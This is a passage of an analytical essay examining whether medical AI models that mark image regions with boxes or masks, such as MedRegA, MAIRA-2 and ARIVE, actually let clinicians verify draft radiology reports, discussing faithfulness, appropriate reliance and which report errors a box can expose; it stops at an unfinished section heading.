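# Can medical AI models that mark image regions justify their outputs to clinicians?

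## What region-level grounding is and what it is asked to justify

Region-level grounding links a word or sentence in a model's output to a marked part of an image. In medicine, the output is usually a draft report on a scan, and the mark is usually a rectangle. For example, the software writes that there is a nodule in the right lung and draws a box where the nodule should be. Many of these models work on chest X-rays. Their makers present the boxes as a way to make the output interpretable, meaning roughly that a doctor can see what a sentence refers to and check it. How well this works depends on how radiology reports go wrong and on what exactly the box is supposed to show.

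### Radiology reports and their errors

A radiologist writes a report for the doctor who ordered the scan. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests starting with details of the patient and the examination, followed by the relevant clinical information and the body of the report. The main part of the body is the findings, which describe what is visible and compare it with any earlier scans. The impression comes next and gives a short conclusion, with a diagnosis if possible. For example, the findings might describe an enlarged heart and fluid at the base of both lungs, and the impression might be "probable heart failure".

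A good deal of a report describes what is absent. "No pneumothorax" (no air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) can be the answer the referring doctor wanted. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* counted the words in 6,000 reports of all kinds and found that 15% belonged to negative or speculative statements unrelated to any abnormal finding. But only three of the six international guidelines compared in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* recommended reporting normal findings, so when a report doesn't mention something, the reader cannot always tell whether the radiologist checked it and found it normal.

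A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a scan, it typically divides the image into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and passes these to a language model, which writes the report one word fragment at a time. Each fragment depends on the image, any accompanying text (such as the reason for the scan or an earlier report), and the words already written. Because radiology reports are repetitive, a model trained on many of them can write fluently even when the image doesn't support what it writes.

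Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, ran one such model on 3,000 chest X-rays and compared its drafts with the radiologists' own reports. How closely a draft's impression matched the radiologist's in meaning was only weakly correlated with how well its findings reproduced the clinical facts (0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A radiologist then read 100 of the drafts. About 23 missed a subtle or borderline abnormality, 12 raised an unnecessary alarm, 6 put a finding on the wrong side, and 5 turned a negative into a positive or misstated the degree of certainty. These counts are rough because there was only one reader, but the kinds of error are familiar. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a scoring method for generated reports, sorts errors into false findings, missing findings, and mistakes about real findings, such as their side, severity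 or size, and weights them by consequence. Naming the wrong lung counts as serious, as does mismeasuring a nodule under 6 mm by more than 2 mm, but writing "apical" for "lateral" within the same lobe counts as negligible.

Stronger models can come close to radiologists in report quality. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists reviewed AI and original reports for 600 studies, half of them chosen to be rich in tubes and catheters. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the originals. Omissions were more common, with at least one needed sentence missing from 12.7% of the AI reports and 8.0% of the originals. At these rates, a clinician will usually be reading a sound report, but a wrong sentence may look no different from the correct ones around it.

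### Boxes, grounded reports and heatmaps

A bounding box is a rectangle that marks a region of an image, defined by the coordinates of two opposite corners. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines a grounded report as a list of sentences, each describing at most one finding and each with zero or more marked regions. Sentences such as "No pneumothorax" and "lungs are clear" get no box, and neither does disease too widespread to have a particular location. A finding that the model missed has no sentence and therefore no box. Boxes can therefore help clinicians check directly for invented findings and wrong locations, and less directly for wrong severity, but they don't help with omissions, which Sharma and colleagues found to be the larger gap between the AI and the radiologists.

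Boxes that look identical can be produced in different ways. Some models output the box as part of their answer. *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026) describes a model that generates the coordinates as text, just as it generates words. In other systems, a second model adds the boxes later. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) describes a pipeline in which one model writes the report, software splits it into sentences, and another model takes each sentence together with the image and returns boxes for it. The sentence cannot have depended on the box in this case, because it was written first, but it may still have depended on the pixels inside the box.

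A heatmap, unlike a box in a model's answer, is a coloured overlay that estimates which pixels influenced the output. Researchers compute it from the model's internal workings or from its reactions to altered images. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses heatmaps of this sort to examine a report-drafting model. A box is closer to another statement about the patient, which can be right or wrong as the words can, and nothing in its definition guarantees that it influenced them. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered parts of chest X-rays to see which parts changed the answers of several medical models, and judged the models' heatmaps "reassuring but not faithful". They left open whether models that output regions explicitly do any better, so their result may not apply to boxes.

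### Four claims about a box

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Bilingual Multimodal Large Language Model for Diverse Biomedical Tasks*, make the case for regions with a brain scan. A model without region training placed the lesion on the wrong side and labelled it as swelling, where radiologists had noted a tumour. Errors of this kind, they argue, make a report difficult for clinicians to verify, trust or revise. Bannur and colleagues likewise hold that a useful draft must be easy to verify. But verifying a sentence and trusting a system are different things, and the word "interpretable" tends to cover both, along with a suggestion that the box reveals how the sentence came about. There are at least four claims here:

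1. The region is in the right place.
2. The sentence depends on the region, so that a relevant change there would change the sentence.
3. Clinicians accept right output and reject wrong output more often when they see the region.
4. Clinicians are right to trust the system.

An invented case shows how they come apart. A model receives a chest X-ray and writes "nodule in the right upper lobe", with a box. (A nodule is a small rounded spot, often harmless and occasionally an early cancer.)

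Suppose the box encloses a real nodule, but the referral note, which the model also received, mentioned a known nodule in the right upper lobe. The model may have taken the sentence from the note and only then located the spot that fitted it. If so, the region is right but the sentence does not depend on it, and the model would write the same sentence if the nodule were erased from the image. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about grounded reports in general, that boxes indicate where a finding is but leave unresolved how the evidence there shaped the report.

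Even if the sentence does depend on the region, and disappears when the nodule is removed, clinicians may be no better off. Suppose that in another patient the same model reacts to a place where a rib crosses a blood vessel, and writes the same sentence with an equally neat box. A tired junior doctor accepts both findings. An experienced doctor would have accepted the first and rejected the second without any box. Seeing the region has not improved either doctor's decisions.

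Suppose instead that, in a careful experiment, readers who saw the boxes rejected more of the false nodules. The experiment compares two ways of using the system, and the better one may still be poor. The model might miss a third of all nodules and draw no boxes around them, or it might do badly on images from portable X-ray machines at a hospital outside the experiment. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as the belief that a system will keep to a particular contract, which must be explicit. A clinician could therefore be right to trust this model to describe a nodule it has found, but wrong to trust it to find every nodule.

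Marked regions can also help users without showing how a model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, even though the highlights are unrelated to its reasoning. A model that drew tidy boxes beside true sentences and stray ones beside false sentences would help radiologists in the same way. A system with no boxes might also deserve trust because of its test record. Each of the four claims therefore needs its own evidence.

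### Plausibility, faithfulness and appropriate reliance

Jacovi and Goldberg's example relies on a common distinction in this literature between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what actually produced the model's output. If the rib crossing triggered the word "nodule", a box over it is faithful but implausible to a trained eye, and it is useful because it exposes the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human judgements of an explanation nor comparison with human-made answers can measure faithfulness. Overlap between a model's box and a radiologist's box can therefore show that the region is in the right place, but not that the model's sentence depended on it.

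Testing for dependence is harder because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests, such as erasing part of the input and checking how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. That seems sensible for boxes, since a model might rely on the marked region for large nodules and on the referral note for faint ones.

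On the human side, the matching idea is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is observable behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, which can result from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used novices, so the review provides little evidence about specialists reading scans.

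Two rates measure appropriate reliance, namely how often a person who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often a person who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports rates of 64.3% and 64.6% for physicians using an assistant that cites sources. Their accuracy rose overall, but when they judged that a citation supported a wrong answer, they abandoned a right one in 15 of 23 cases. These citations were to text, not regions of a scan, but a box on a scan also gives clinicians something to check and looks like support before anyone has checked it.

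### Justifying an output and inspiring confidence

Here, justifying an output means giving a clinician good grounds to accept this output for this patient, which is different from making the clinician feel confident. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review that makes the same distinction about trust, which should be appropriate rather than as high as possible.

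Ferrario (2024) argues in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* that a physician's degree of belief that a system is trustworthy is justified if it comes from a way of assessing the system that tends to bring perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness. A physician who trusts a good model because its boxes look professional is right only by luck. *Putting explainable AI in context* is more sceptical of technical evidence, and argues that neither accuracy scores nor heatmaps can justify trust, because they leave open why doctors should trust the people who designed the system.

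A clinician who knows from a system's track record that 4.6% of its reports contain a critical error has good reason to expect the next report to contain none, but can't tell which reports do. A box on the image seems to supply this information, but it does so only if neat boxes accompany a larger share of right sentences than of wrong ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model writes "nodule in the right upper lobe" for 100 patients and is right about 90. If neat boxes accompany 80% of both the right and the wrong sentences, then 72 of the 80 sentences with neat boxes are right. That is still 90%, so the clinician may feel surer but has no reason to. If neat boxes accompany 80% of the right sentences but only 20% of the wrong ones, then 72 of the 74 sentences with neat boxes are right, or 97%. Only 18 of the 26 sentences with untidy boxes are right, so an untidy box becomes a warning.

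A clinician can also disregard how the box looks and examine the spot it marks. The grounds for the finding are then whatever is visible there, and the box has only saved a search. This works for "nodule" but less well for the rest of a typical sentence, such as "8 mm, unchanged since March". The clinician can measure 8 mm inside the box but needs the March scan to check "unchanged". *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a system for drafting radiology reports, distinguishes the grounding of a finding from the grounding of the details written about it, and gives an example of a generated report in which the details failed.

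## How the models tie sentences to regions

A language model builds its text one fragment at a time, so a region can shape a sentence only if the region comes first, either as coordinates or as a piece of the image. Models differ in whether the region or the sentence comes first. They also differ in where their developers got the boxes for training, which limits what a box can mean.

### Detecting the anatomy first

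In 2023, Tanida, Müller and colleagues, in *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation*, described what they believed to be the first report generator that tied its sentences to anatomical structures. It processes a chest X-ray in four steps:

1. An object detector draws a box around each of 29 anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and condenses the image inside each box into 1,024 numbers.
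2. A classifier uses these numbers to select the regions worth describing, because radiologists usually mention only a handful.
3. A small language model receives the numbers for one selected region at a time and writes a sentence or two about it.
4. Software deletes near-duplicates, keeping the longer of two similar sentences, and joins the rest into a report.

The language model processes each region separately, so a radiologist can also pick a single region, or draw a new box by hand, and get a description of that area alone.

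Here the model writes about a region using only that region's features. When it describes the left lung, it gets no other view of the image, no referral note and no sentences about other regions. The region's features still carry some information from the surroundings, because the detector computes them over the whole X-ray before it cuts out the part inside the box.

Chen, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model with Region-guided Referring and Grounding for CT Report Generation*, object that this separation neglects the relationships between regions. Fluid at the base of both lungs and an enlarged heart together suggest heart failure, but a model that receives one region at a time cannot combine them. Another problem, raised by Bannur and colleagues, is that a single sentence in a radiologist's report can describe several findings in several places. The boxes also mark anatomy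 rather than disease, so a sentence about a small nodule comes with a box around a lung or part of one.

The training boxes came from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset built on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports from a Boston hospital. For each frontal X-ray, Chest ImaGenome gives boxes for the 29 regions and lists the report sentences that describe each one. Software produced nearly all of these boxes and sentence matches, and people annotated only a small subset by hand. Tanida and colleagues trained on 166,512 of these images. Two later systems, MedRegA and ARIVE, learned from the same boxes, so a systematic error in the boxes could affect all three systems.

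### MedRegA: coordinates written as text

MedRegA, a model by Wang and colleagues, handles X-rays, CT and MRI scans, tissue slides, skin photographs and several other kinds of image, in English and Chinese. Its language model writes the boxes itself, so it needs no separate detector. Each box consists of four whole numbers from 0 to 999, which give the positions of the left, top, right and bottom edges on the same scale for every image size. On an image 2,000 pixels wide, a left edge at pixel 500 becomes 250. One pair of special markers encloses the four numbers and another encloses the object's name, so that software can find both in the text and draw the rectangle.

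The model learned three tasks:

- **Region to text:** it receives a box and names the organ or abnormality inside.
- **Text to region:** it receives a name and writes the coordinates of one or more boxes.
- **Grounded report:** it receives a scan and writes a report in which each description has a region.

Training treated coordinates like any other text and rewarded the model for predicting the next fragment correctly. This objective does not itself account for distance, so if the correct left edge is 250, predicting 251 counts as a wrong fragment, just like predicting an edge on the other side of the chest.

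For the naming and locating tasks, Wang and colleagues took about 285,000 images from a public dataset that already contained outlines of organs and lesions. They converted the outlines to boxes and inserted them into question templates, which gave about 550,000 examples. Grounded reports were harder to obtain, since hospital reports come without boxes. The team assembled roughly 240,000 from three sources:

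- 225,610 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with boxes for 12 of the Chest ImaGenome regions;
- 6,881 reports from a hospital in Guangzhou, with boxes that experts had drawn around lesions such as brain tumours and lung cancers;
- 10,907 items from the same hospital, with organ boxes that a model had predicted.

A language model first split each hospital report into separate descriptions of the organs it mentioned. To get the organ boxes, the team trained a model on the locating task, used it to find each organ in the scan, and took its predictions as labels. MedRegA therefore learned partly from the predictions of a closely related model. The team used single slices, mostly central ones, from the hospital's three-dimensional scans.

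Two experts then labelled 50 random samples by hand to check the automatic work. The split reports were accurate for 93.33% of sentences, and the boxes for 72%. Wang and colleagues say that most boxes were slightly too large but still enclosed the target, which they consider good enough because they wanted only a rough location. A loose box is reasonable for a large organ such as the liver, but less so for anything small. The check also used few samples, so if it covered one box per sample, a result of 72% is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 83%.

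The mix of sources matters more, I think, than the error rate.

Fewer than 3% of the grounded reports include a box that an expert drew around a lesion. The great majority train the model to draw boxes around organs, whether normal or not, so "the left lung is clear" gets a box around the left lung. Such a box can be correctly placed even when the sentence is false, because it only marks where the lung is.

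MedRegA can also use regions before it answers, a procedure Wang and colleagues call Regional CoT (chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer). The model first receives the image and a request to find the abnormal areas, and writes their coordinates. It then receives the image again, with those coordinates and the actual question, and answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on answering questions and choosing diagnoses from a list, and scores rose on all five benchmarks. They did not test it on writing reports.

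Regional CoT puts the boxes from the model's first pass into a second prompt. That prompt describes each region with four numbers and includes no enlarged view of it, so the model still has to relate the numbers to its view of the whole image. Chen and colleagues suggest that coordinates in a prompt may work less well than detailed features of the region itself. Mistakes in the first pass also carry over. For example, if the model marks a harmless crossing of a rib and a vessel, the second prompt presents that spot as abnormal.

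### MAIRA-2: a list of findings

MAIRA-2, a model by Bannur and colleagues, works only on chest X-rays. It writes each finding as a sentence, followed by boxes if the finding has a location. The box coordinates refer to a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each about five pixels wide because the input image is 518 pixels across. The model's vocabulary has 100 items for horizontal positions and another 100 for vertical ones. Bannur and colleagues kept the two sets separate to help the model learn that the directions differ.

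The model completes each sentence before generating the first coordinate, so the box can depend on the sentence but not the reverse. The sentence can still depend on the boxes of earlier findings, which remain in the text. The same model can also repeat a phrase written by someone else and add boxes to it. In both cases it locates a region that fits the words, so a well-placed box shows that the model can find something matching the sentence, but not how the sentence was produced.

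Besides the current frontal X-ray, MAIRA-2 can receive a side view, the previous frontal X-ray, the previous report, and the stated reason for the examination, so a sentence in its report could come from any of these. Bannur and colleagues suspect, from their own tests, that the model sometimes relies on the text it is given as a shortcut. The boxes always lie on the current frontal X-ray, and under the annotation rules, a finding visible only from the side gets no box.

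Statements of absence get no box either. The main reason is that a box for a claim like "no pneumothorax", which is about the whole space around both lungs, would cover most of the image. The rules treat an anatomical term as having a location only if its box would cover less than half the image, so "lungs are clear" counts as having none. The rules also leave "no left apical pneumothorax" unmarked, even though it refers to a small area, the top of the left lung. This convention keeps the meaning of a box simple, because a box then indicates that something there is abnormal. However, it gives clinicians who want to check an absence no help in finding where to look.

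The convention requires many small decisions about what is abnormal. Misplaced tubes and healing fractures count as findings, but correctly placed tubes and healed fractures do not. A heart described as at the "upper limits of normal" generally gets no box, whereas a "borderline" one does. A missing box can therefore reflect a rule about wording as well as a judgement about the patient.

Of the 510,848 examples used to train MAIRA-2, 72,226 (14%) were grounded reports. Human annotators labeled these, so the labels differ in kind from MedRegA's organ boxes. The labels are still not uniform, because most came from a set with slightly different guidelines, under which annotators drew fewer and larger boxes, especially for findings on both sides of the chest. For example, fluid around both lungs might correctly get one wide box or two narrow ones.

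Before annotation, GPT-4 split the original reports into sentences with one finding each and removed speculation and interpretation. For example, a sentence about diffuse opacities "which may indicate" pneumonia kept only the opacities. When Bannur and colleagues applied the same processing to a set of MIMIC-CXR reports, it removed more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia. This makes sense because the inference to pneumonia, unlike the opacity itself, has no location on the image. As a result, these grounded reports mostly leave out the diagnosis, which is often what the referring doctor wants to know.

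### ARIVE: cropping regions during written reasoning

ARIVE, the system of Huang and colleagues, puts regions into the middle of the writing. It starts with the current chest X-ray, the reason for the examination and, if they exist, the previous X-ray and report. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The model begins to write out its reasoning about the image.
2. At some point it writes the name of an anatomical region and the coordinates of a box.
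3. Software cuts that area out of the X-ray, and a second image encoder converts the crop into numbers, which go into the text at that point.
4. The model continues its reasoning with the crop available, and either requests another region or finishes.
5. It writes the report.

The model first outputs a box, then takes the cropped region as input for the steps that follow. This gives it the region's image content as well as its position, whereas Regional CoT provides only the position.

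To teach the model this pattern, Huang and colleagues needed examples of reasoning that included image regions. None existed for MIMIC-CXR, so they made 159,416 from finished reports. A language model, working from text alone, rewrote each report as a first-person account of reading the X-ray. They instructed it to keep every finding, treat the report as the authority, and follow the order of radiologist-style examples, which go from tubes and airways through the lungs and heart to the bones and a summary. The same language model then inserted boxes from Chest ImaGenome, each immediately before the sentence about its region. The finished accounts average 400 words and almost six regions.

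In these examples, a region appears before its interpretation, but the sentence existed before the box and the conclusion before the reasoning. The radiologist may have noticed the fluid at a glance and checked the heart afterwards, or considered pneumonia and dropped it, or studied the top of the right lung and found nothing worth mentioning. A report preserves little of this, and a language model that already has the conclusion can only supply plausible reasoning for it. Huang and colleagues accept that the examples are not faithful reconstructions of how radiologists think. A model trained on them may still use its crops, but the human-sounding narrative is not evidence that it does.

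The training data also cover regions unevenly, with 152,734 boxes around the whole right lung and only 4,757 around its upper zone. For a nodule in the right upper lobe, the model has mostly learned to select the entire lung.

After learning to imitate the examples, ARIVE went through a round of reinforcement learning. The model wrote five versions for each X-ray, software scored them, and training made the better-scoring versions more likely. The score combined four rewards with equal weight, after adjusting each for its average and spread among the five versions:

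- how well the requested regions matched the reference regions;
- whether the reasoning contained the right observations, out of a standard list of 14;
- whether the final report contained the right observations from the same list;
- how well the medical terms in the report, and the relations between them, agreed with the radiologist's report.

The region reward uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A reference region that the model never requests scores zero, and rare regions have more weight. The reward drops by 0.05 for each region requested beyond the number in the reference. For example, the reference might list two regions of equal weight while the model requests three. If one of the three matches a reference region with an IoU of 0.8 and the other two match nothing, the reward is (0.8 + 0) / 2 − 0.05 = 0.35.

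All four rewards compare the output with a reference. None measures whether altering a crop changes the text. A version of the model that ignored its crops but requested the right regions and reached the right findings would therefore score as well as one that used them.

### CT scans and masks

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, so a rectangle on one slice only crudely marks a three-dimensional structure. Many recent systems therefore use masks, which mark every pixel of a structure in an image, or every small cube of it in a volume. Masks follow the outline of an organ or tumour and can look far more precise than boxes, but systems use them at the same points in the process.

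Chen and colleagues use masks as inputs for chest CT. A segmentation program automatically outlines up to ten areas, such as the lungs, heart and thyroid. The system crops each area, which lets it keep more detail than it could for the full scan. It then encodes the crop for texture and the mask for size and position. The language model receives these encodings and a compressed view of the whole scan, then names and describes each region.

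The segmentation program identifies each region, but Chen and colleagues withhold the names from the language model and shuffle the order of the regions. A model given the name "lung" might produce the usual sentences about lungs without using the image. Without the names, it must at least use the image features to identify each region. *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* (2025) also gives masks to the report-writing model as additional inputs.

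Other models produce a mask along with the text. In *MIMO* (2025), the language model writes a special marker after the name of a structure. A separate decoder combines the model's internal representation of that marker with its own encoding of the image to draw the mask. *MedPixel* (2026) traces this approach to LISA, a model that segments images according to plain-language instructions. Because the decoder in *MIMO* encodes the image separately, an accurate mask may depend more on the decoder than on what the language model took from that area when it chose its words.

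Gu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Pixels*, use similar markers in a system that answers questions about medical images, and describe its masks as "strictly consistent" with the written diagnoses. This consistency is useful, but the system bases the mask on the language model's reasoning, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the mask will mark whatever fits it best. *MedSIGHT* (2026) combines both directions, with condensed information about regions going into the language model and masks coming out.

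Some systems add the mask after the report is written. *EviGround-CT* (2026) generates a chest CT report, extracts the positive findings, and predicts a mask for each, which it calls a "candidate evidence region." The mask is a proposal about where support for the sentence might lie. The prompts in *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) vary. One asks the model to identify and segment all abnormal findings in the lungs and airways, and another gives it an excerpt from a report and asks for the matching area, though the two masks could look the same on a screen.

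### What else a sentence can draw on

A model that marks a region before writing a sentence may still draw on other sources for that sentence. The fewer other sources it has, the stronger the order is as evidence that the sentence is based on the region.

| Design | When the region arrives | What else the text can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Tanida and colleagues | Before the sentence, as image features | Only the words already written about that region |
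| Chen and colleagues | Before the report, as image features and masks | The whole scan and the other regions |
| MedRegA, grounded report | During the report, as coordinates | The whole image |
| MedRegA, Regional CoT | Before the answer, as coordinates | The whole image and the question |
| MAIRA-2 | After each sentence | Up to three images, the previous report and the referral text |
| ARIVE | Before the interpretation, as a crop | The whole X-ray, the previous X-ray and report, the referral text and the reasoning so far |
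| *EviGround-CT* | After the report | The whole scan |

For the patient whose referral note mentions a known nodule in the right upper lobe, ARIVE could request a crop of the right lung and still take its sentence from the note. Tanida and colleagues' language model can't do this because it never receives the note. It also receives no earlier scan, so it has no basis for writing that the nodule is unchanged since March. Radiologists routinely rely on notes and earlier scans, and newer systems include them because they improve the systems' reports. But they also give a system more sources for a sentence other than the region shown beside it.

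## The case that a marked region lets clinicians check the claim

Makers of grounded models can concede that a sentence may have come from the referral note and still defend the box. A clinician who wants to know whether a patient has a nodule doesn't need to know how the software arrived at the word. The box gives a place to look, the clinician looks, and the sentence stands or falls on what is there. In steps:

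1. Draft reports contain errors, so a clinician has to check them before anyone acts on them.
2. A sentence such as "nodule in the right upper lobe" implies that something with a recognisable appearance is visible in a particular place.
3. The box marks that place and saves the clinician a search.
4. The clinician knows what a nodule looks like and can judge whether one is there.
5. The clinician can therefore accept or reject the sentence on the evidence of the image, without relying on the model's word.

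Both sides accept the first step, and the proof-of-concept study *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* starts from the same premise. The other steps hold only for some sentences.

A clinician can check the model's sentence against the marked region even if the model didn't rely on that region to write it, as long as the region is roughly right. When the region is wrong, the clinician finds nothing there and can't tell from that alone whether the model invented the finding or marked the wrong place.

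### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve a person's decisions only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Their main example is an AI that answers whether any route leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. If the AI only says "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze, but if it draws the route, the person can quickly trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. The person doesn't need to know how the AI found the route. Fok and Weld hold that, for a single decision, whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer matters less than whether the person can check that answer.

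Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if the person can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time alone, with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose right answers the person always recognises. The person accepts those and works out the rest unaided, so the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it rises to 98%. This assumes that checking never fails and that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder than average for the person, which is optimistic for faint findings on an X-ray.

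Fok and Weld also sorted 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanations let people check its answers. In the five tasks where the explanations allowed this, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, and the five tasks that allowed checking involved mazes, trivia and multiple-choice questions.

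They also list medical applications among the tasks where explanations usually don't allow checking. They mostly mean explanations that show which features influenced a model. A box around a visible nodule is closer to the route through the maze, but the person checking it needs to know the task. Anyone can see that a route crosses a wall, while checking a prostate scan takes some knowledge of where the prostate lies and what a tumour looks like.

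### What the makers cite and what clinicians asked for

Tanida and colleagues write that grounding lets radiologists "easily verify" each sentence, and that this may increase trust. They cite an ethics statement from radiology societies, a review of social science research on explanation, and an overview of interpretability in radiology. All three predate the system, so none could have tested whether its boxes help. Tanida and colleagues also acknowledge that detailed explanations may worsen automation bias, but say they "believe" theirs encourage manual checking.

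Bannur and colleagues more cautiously hypothesize that grounding will support verification. They cite a 2023 pilot experiment by Bernstein and colleagues on how incorrect AI results affect radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays. They also hope that boxes help people understand the image, and for this they cite interviews by Yildirim, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Healthcare AI*. More than half of the interview study's authors also worked on MAIRA-2.

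The interviewers showed click-through mock-ups, with no working model behind them, to five radiologists and eight other clinicians in the UK and the US. The radiologists saw a draft report whose findings they could view on the image, edit or delete. They mainly hoped to save time, and all five said such drafts would be valuable if they were nearly always right. Four would accept correcting at most about one report in ten, and the fifth, a trainee, three in ten. They wanted short findings instead of prose, and four suggested showing how confident the system was in each finding.

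The eight clinicians saw a different mock-up, which highlighted a radiology report's findings on the image. All found this helpful, especially for CT, where they currently have to scroll to the slice the report mentions. Most said they had no training in reading CT scans. One described a scan with several abnormal areas and said that the bleeding and the inflammation "look similar to me". Another, discussing a summary of a patient's earlier scans, said that with linked images "you can corroborate".

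This is good evidence that clinicians want to see where a finding is, but much weaker evidence that they could use a box to catch an AI's mistakes. The clinicians were commenting on help with a report they were already reviewing. A doctor who can't distinguish bleeding from inflammation can use a box to follow a radiologist's report, but not to notice that an AI has confused the two. Yildirim and colleagues call the feedback speculative. They recruited participants through personal contacts, and the group leaned towards senior doctors familiar with AI.

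Bannur and colleagues conclude from the interviews that radiologists can usually find something like "left lung consolidation" (an area where fluid or other material has replaced the air) from the words alone. Boxes help more with small or overlapping findings, such as a mass behind the heart, with complex scans, and with scans outside the reader's specialty. Readers working outside their specialty have the most to gain from being shown where to look, but they are also less able to judge what is there.

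### Which errors a box exposes

A box is most useful when the model reports a finding that isn't there. With the rib crossing that the model reported as a nodule, a box lets a radiologist who doubts the sentence look at a single spot and recognise the crossing, instead of searching the whole upper lobe. Bannur and colleagues found that MAIRA-2 often draws boxes for incorrect sentences, which counts against its accuracy but gives the reader something to check. Larger boxes save less searching, and a box around an entire lung saves very little.

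An empty box is good reason to doubt the sentence, but it doesn't show that the lobe is clear, because the model may have misplaced the box. Fok and Weld make the same point about the maze, where a drawn route that crosses a wall is wrong but doesn't prove that no other route exists. A box may also make an ambiguous spot look more suspicious than it is. One radiologist on Yildirim's team preferred typing a question to selecting a region for a tool to look up, because once he had selected a lump, "anything might look like a lump".

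An error about which side a finding is on is easy to catch when the sentence and the box disagree. If the model writes "left" but draws the box over the right lung, anyone who knows that a chest X-ray shows the patient's right side on the viewer's left can spot the error, and software could flag it. If both are on the wrong side, the box encloses normal lung, and a clinician who looks there will find nothing. This is probably the more common case in a model like MAIRA-2, where the box follows the sentence. The real finding is then on the other side without a box, and if the clinician only deletes the sentence, the report will omit that finding.

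Boxes are less helpful for checking severity. In one of Tanida and colleagues' examples, their model described a "moderate" amount of fluid around the left lung, where the radiologist had reported a possible small amount. A box shows the reader where the fluid is, but the reader still has to decide what counts as moderate. A nodule's size is easier to check because the reader can measure it. The model's sentence about the fluid also called it unchanged, although the model had no earlier X-ray for comparison. GREEN, a scoring method that Huang and colleagues use, counts such errors in comparing images separately from errors of severity. A mark on the current image can't reveal these comparison errors.

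The box can even mislead when it marks the right place but the diagnosis is wrong. Another of Tanida and colleagues' examples reads "Right lower lobe pneumonia", with a box over the middle of the right lung. The radiologist had described a subtle, persistent opacity in the middle to lower part of that lung, which might be the remains of a pneumonia the patient was known to have had. A reader who checks the box will find a hazy patch, as the sentence implies, but can't tell from it whether the infection is new or old.

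Fok and Weld's three-exit version of the maze works the same way. The AI names the nearest exit and draws the route to it. The route may be valid, but the person can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld predict, but have not tested, that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would help. The medical equivalent would be to show the evidence for pneumonia beside the evidence for its alternatives. A single box can't do this, because the alternatives are all explanations of the same patch.

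MAIRA-2 mostly avoids the problem by leaving such interpretations out of its grounded reports. Some of the radiologists interviewed might approve, because they regarded the impression as their own work, and one called it the "doctor bit".

Checking the boxes a model draws does not reveal findings it left out. A chest radiologist reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's reports for Bannur and colleagues and accepted 123 of the 135 sentences as they stood. Of the 25 errors the radiologist recorded, 15 were omissions, including the only two with significant clinical implications. Checking every box in those reports perfectly would still have left most of the errors in place, though this was a small sample with one reader.

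Marked regions are almost as little help in catching false statements of absence. MAIRA-2 draws no box for "no pneumothorax". Tanida and colleagues' model does attach regions to such sentences, and in one example it marks the left lung for "There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax". That shows the reader which area the statement covers, but checking it still means searching the whole area, as the radiologist had to do in the first place. An oncologist in the interviews thought that an assistant asked to confirm that there was no small pneumothorax should answer "No, you can't".

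### Reading the image first

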